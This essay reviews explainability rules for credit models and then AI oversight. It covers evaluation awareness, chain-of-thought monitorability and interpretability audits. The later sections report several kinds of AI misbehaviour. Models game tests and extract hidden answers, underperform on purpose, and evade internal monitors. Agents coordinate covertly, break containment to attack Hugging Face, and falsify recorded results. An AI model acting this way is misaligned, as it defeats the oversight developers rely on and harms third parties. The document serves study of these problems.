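For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, in what is called an adverse-action notice. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in 2023 that lenders should not tick the closest reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else.

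The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. One reason it gave in the Federal Register (2025) was that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the statute and its regulation require them, but they now have less official guidance on how this duty applies to complex models, and the CFPB is less likely to take action against them.

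The change is larger for groups. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that a new rule removed the test, effective 21 July 2026, though courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The CFPB had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The consumer-law centre NCLC objects that the change contradicts 50 years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority.

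The accounting firm KPMG notes that lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender that subtracts points for an applicant's sex would still break the rules. But under the new rule, the address requirement in the example would not be unlawful merely because it harms group B more. The CFPB no longer looks for disparities that only a comparison of many cases can reveal, though an applicant can still demand the reasons for the decision in her own case.

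Banks have also had to satisfy supervisors that their models work. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, saying that people independent of a model's developers should assess whether its design is sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. A reviewer has to understand how the model works to assess its design, so validation in this sense already includes some explanation.

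This kind of validation protects a bank much better than it protects the people the bank refuses. Defaults appear in the bank's accounts, so the bank has a strong reason to look for loans it should not have approved. The accounts don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model could refuse far too many of them and still look sound.

### What members of the public preferred

Two British citizens' juries considered how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days in February 2019 hearing experts and discussing four settings. In each, they chose between a system less accurate than human experts that explained its decisions fully, one as accurate as experts that gave partial explanations, and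 one more accurate than experts that gave none. They voted as follows:

| Setting | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

When asked directly, 10 of the 36 jurors considered it at least fairly important for a stroke patient to receive an explanation, compared with 24 for a job applicant and 26 for someone in the criminal justice system. Jurors wanted stroke patients to survive and donated kidneys to be used. In recruitment, many doubted that there was a single best candidate, and thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data in the cases outside healthcare, and some expected explanations to help people notice and challenge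 it.

One weakness in the comparison between settings is that the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were users of the systems rather than people subject to their decisions. The two juries also differed on recruitment. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose partial explanations.

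None of the settings involved credit. A refused borrower is more like a rejected job applicant than a stroke patient, because she can change something and apply again. The jurors might well have wanted her to have an explanation. The organisers built a trade-off between accuracy and explanation into the juries' choices, but it might not arise in credit decisions. Credit models mostly use tables of incomes, debts and past payments, and readable models often do as well as complex ones on such data.

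## Language models that can recognise a test

A credit model does one job, using the same few facts about every applicant. A large language model, which produces text a word or part of a word at a time, might summarise a contract and then repair a program. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, meaning that software lets the model issue commands, read the results and continue for hours without anyone approving each step.

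Jacovi and colleagues tie trustworthiness to a contract for a stated task, but nobody can list all the tasks people will give a language model. Testers can sample from past requests, but users keep bringing new ones, and a long task can go wrong in ways that don't come up in short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes failures that the company saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and that its earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from these failures.

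Language models, unlike simpler systems, can behave differently when they recognise a test. A mammography program gives an image the same score whether or not the image belongs to a trial, but a language model's output depends on everything in its input, including clues that a situation is artificial. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during those tests. A language model could develop a similar pattern without anyone programming it, through training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations.

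Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and 1 per cent of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). If it rarely mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use will be close to 10 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make the 2.8 per cent figure more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5 per cent, and the developer may report that misbehaviour has halved even though the rate in use hasn't changed.

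### Measuring evaluation awareness

One way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not whether the possibility of a test affects its behaviour when nobody asks.

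OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, came closer to answering that in September 2025. They tried to stop two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, from taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They taught the models to reason from written rules against such actions. Across 26 kinds of test not used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

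But the trained models also mentioned tests more often in their reasoning. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning and let the models continue. The models acted covertly less often when the altered reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, but the researchers could not say how much.

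Other testers count how often a model raises the possibility of a test unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model did this in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. Apollo found the same behaviour in 58 per cent of its own scenarios, up from 22 per cent for an earlier Claude model. The two figures for Sonnet 4.5 differ so much because they depend on how artificial the scenarios look as well as on the model. Both are lower limits on how often the model recognises a test, since it might do so without mentioning it.

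According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal verdict. Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments.

### A test result that depends on how testers score cheating

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Bad behaviour can be hard to interpret too, as the research nonprofit METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

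METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

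Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and β is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes:

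| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Suppose the model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails four. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 33 per cent if the testers discard those attempts. The choice could therefore put the estimated horizon on either side of 16 hours. Discarding attempts also leaves less data, and METR had none left for several of its most informative long tasks.

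Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants a program written needs to know how often the model will write it, so it should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do without cheating can't use that figure, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. A successful cheat passes the automatic check, so testers can't identify it from the score. They have to examine how the model got its result, which is the kind of question supporters of the validation view had hoped to avoid.

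METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR also drew some reassurance from the misbehaviour, because the model's cheating and concealment were so obvious that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught anything worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result would then be ambiguous, and METR argues that only deep access to a company's internal systems could resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

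### The chain of thought as an explanation

METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Unlike a saliency map, this text comes from the model itself and is part of its calculation, because the model's later words depend on it. But the model performs billions of operations for each word, and most of them leave no trace in the text.

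In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Of the two models tested, both from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

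These figures allow for answers that change by chance. Suppose each question has four options, and a hint points to an option the model did not choose without it. On 100 such questions, the model switches to the hinted answer 40 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. Chance then accounts for about five switches per option, so the hint caused about 35 of the 40. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 cases, the corrected rate is 10 out of 35, or 29 per cent.

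In another experiment, the team trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that planted clues pointed to. The model learned to use the clue more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups its reasoning mentioned the clue less than 2 per cent of the time. A reader would instead have seen a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

Most of these hints were easy to use, so a model could follow one without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR published similar experiments with hints that took several steps to work out. When the models needed written reasoning to use a hint, that reasoning nearly always revealed that they had used it. Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that summer. The chain of thought therefore seems more dependable for hard tasks than for easy ones, and a complicated plan to do harm is presumably a hard task. But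 a model's successor may be able to do the same task without writing out its reasoning.

Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor (another language model that looks for misbehaviour) caught 95 per cent of one kind of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating but mentioned it less. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the chain of thought. But Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the programs that assign rewards had read the reasoning in some training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less informative, and Redwood, the outside reviewer, mostly agreed.

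### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It is a more practical standard than faithfulness. A chain of thought might omit most of the calculation and still be monitorable if it mentions the parts that matter for safety.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that monitorability had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the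 system card's finding that the decline held across most output lengths.

Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. The trade publication Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. This could make the chain of thought less useful as evidence, because it has been useful partly because models have had trouble shaping it to suit a reader.

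OpenAI adds that the evasion occurred largely in tests where it had told the model to evade. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That agrees with the 2025 experiments on difficult hints.

The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The decline in monitorability makes this result harder to interpret, because fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in 100 tasks and monitors had caught 80, while Astra received 40 flags. If the monitors still caught 80 per cent of cases, Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks. If they caught only 40 per cent, it misbehaved in 100, as many as before.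 Detection may not have fallen nearly that far, since monitors can also examine what the model does.

Fortune (2026) reports another concern about Astra, which uses a looped transformer. This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation between words. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

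### Looking inside the model

One alternative is to examine the model's calculations. At each stage, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, change the pattern, and check whether the output changes as expected.

To find a pattern for "this is a test", they can run the model on two sets of prompts, one from tests and one from real use, and subtract the average activations:

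v = mean(h | test prompts) − mean(h | real prompts)

Here h is the list of activations and v is the direction in which the two sets differ. A probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt point in that direction. To change the model's behaviour, researchers add a multiple of v:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α should make the model treat a prompt less like a test. If behaviour then changes more than it does for a random direction of the same size, the model probably uses what v represents. But v may represent some other difference between the two sets of prompts. For instance, if the test prompts are tidier than the real ones, v may represent tidiness, just as a detector can learn the hospital's side markers.

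Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this approach in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a highlighted word, because the change produced the predicted result. The researchers also found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school, which was plausible but didn't match the method the researchers had found.

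The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even a successful result describes only one response, but a developer needs to know about millions of responses.

System cards have begun to use internal measurements to check test results. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model often mentioned tests. The company found directions in the model's activations associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios, suppressed them, and repeated the safety tests. Some of these changes increased the rate of misbehaviour, which suggests that recognising a test had made the model behave better. Anthropic still judged the model an improvement on its predecessors. These results don't prove how the model would behave in real use, since suppressing a direction could have damaged the model or left other signs of recognition intact.

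Tim Hua and colleagues checked the approach in October 2025 on a model whose correct behaviour they knew. They had trained it to add a certain kind of annotation to computer programs in tests but not in real use. When they changed its activations, it behaved during tests as it did in real use, even when the prompt contained clues that it was being tested. The result covers only a fault that the researchers had created, as did the test of saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues ran with planted hospital tags.

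OpenAI now also uses probes during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes first check a model's internal activity. Other models then review the flagged model's reasoning and actions and alert a person if necessary, but they may never review a case that the probes miss.

### Searching for an objective that researchers had planted

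Finding a known concept is easier than finding a fault nobody has described. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find such a fault.

Researchers gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and trained it not to reveal the objective when asked. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was rewarded for.

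Four teams, who knew that the model had a worrying objective, then had up to three days to find out what it was. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders. These programs split the model's activations into many separate features, which researchers label by looking at the text that triggers them. The experiment shows the value of access, but it doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from studying the model's internals, because the same teams also had the training data. That data included documents describing the biases, whereas a harmful objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

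Later work has made these investigations easier to repeat. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated investigator solved the same puzzle in 13 per cent of attempts, and that combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours that they don't admit to. Its automated investigator did best with tools that only send prompts to the model, although tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. So far, the evidence supports giving auditors more access, but not relying on internal inspection alone.

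### Amodei and Nanda on what inspection can promise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for inspection in "The Urgency of Interpretability" in April 2025. He found it unacceptable for people to know so little about systems that might soon be central to the economy and national security. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even if nobody had seen the model do so. He cited the hidden-objective study as an early success and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

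Neel Nanda, who led a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of models, replied the following month in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He supported the research but doubted that it would ever give high confidence that a model was safe. Current tools capture only part of what a model computes and introduce errors. Researchers may not know what deception looks like inside a model, and it may not take the form of a single simple pattern. The hardest problem is proving a negative, because an investigator who finds no deception can't tell whether she missed it.

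Nanda wanted developers to inspect a system's internal calculations as one of several imperfect safeguards, rather than rely on testing alone. A capable deceptive system could behave well whenever it recognised a test, but faking its internal calculations as well would probably be harder.

The two disagree less than their titles suggest. A tool could detect most problems, as Amodei hopes, and still be unable to rule out the most important one. Nanda's proposal needs safeguards that fail in different ways. If a behavioural test and an internal probe each miss 30 per cent of deceptive models, and their failures are independent, only 9 per cent escape both. But if developers train the probe on examples of deception that their tests have already caught, both may miss the same unfamiliar kinds. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tended to fail together, and there is little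 evidence yet on whether safeguards for language models do the same.

Both men have since shifted their positions somewhat. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" that it would stop pursuing nearly complete reverse engineering and work on problems where it could measure progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim the same month, arguing that a real understanding of how models work would be more likely to hold up as they change. Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" still gives inspection an important role, but alongside better training, monitoring and legislation. His 2027 deadline has not yet arrived, and no published method comes close to reliably scanning models for deception.

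### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had already seen part of this behaviour. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that during training in May, agents had begun using a service for installing software to leave one another notes. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which blocked that method but didn't stop the agents from looking for others, and they found another way to use the service.

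Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's account of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions. The investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

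How to prevent this depends on why the agents did it. A developer who thought the agents were trying to get the answers might only guard the answers better, whereas METR's account suggests removing impossible tasks too. That account is still a hypothesis, because the researchers could not run the main model involved to test whether it would have behaved better with tasks it could solve. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of safeguards was also outside the agreed scope.

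The records were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some recorded results of their commands, though only in small, obvious trials. The agents showed little tendency to alter their chains of thought, so these were especially valuable to the three investigators. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls this analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

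OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their enclosure and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying this incident, so the replay resembles a test on training data. A separate incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

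### Safety cases for language models

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case, like those engineers write for driverless cars. It calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

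The idea predates the proposal. In 2024, Anthropic published outlines of safety cases for future models, using a definition of the term from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but wanted an argument that others could check and that would ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such a limit is hard to establish by testing alone, because measuring the rate of rare failures takes very large samples.

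OpenAI's guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should, among other things, track how often a model recognises tests and set a level at which they will stop. They should also prevent the programs that assign rewards from accessing the chain of thought, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. Each of these measures protects the evidence on which the rest of the argument depends. The guidelines don't cover a model's use after training.

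Specialists in older safety-critical industries are not yet satisfied with how AI developers write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the approach needs rethinking from its foundations. An aircraft engineer can draw on decades of known failures when listing hazards, but a language-model developer in early 2026 would have had little reason to list hundreds of isolated agents organising a joint attack.

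By November, OpenAI described safety cases as part of its process and said that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. Internal tests had led to that decision. They found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Models evidently still show some faults in tests, whether or not they recognise that they are being tested.

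Containment also needs outside checks. On 1 October, after a pause, OpenAI resumed its most advanced training without internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess it from inside. One of them, Goodfire, will examine the internals of models during training. Apollo will have six people there for four months, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and will assess four claims:

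1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If monitors would miss the reasoning behind an attempt, the absence of detected attempts is much weaker evidence that none took place. Astra's monitorability has declined, which directly weakens the fourth claim, so the assessors will need evidence from the training data, the models' actions and their internals to support the others.

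Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
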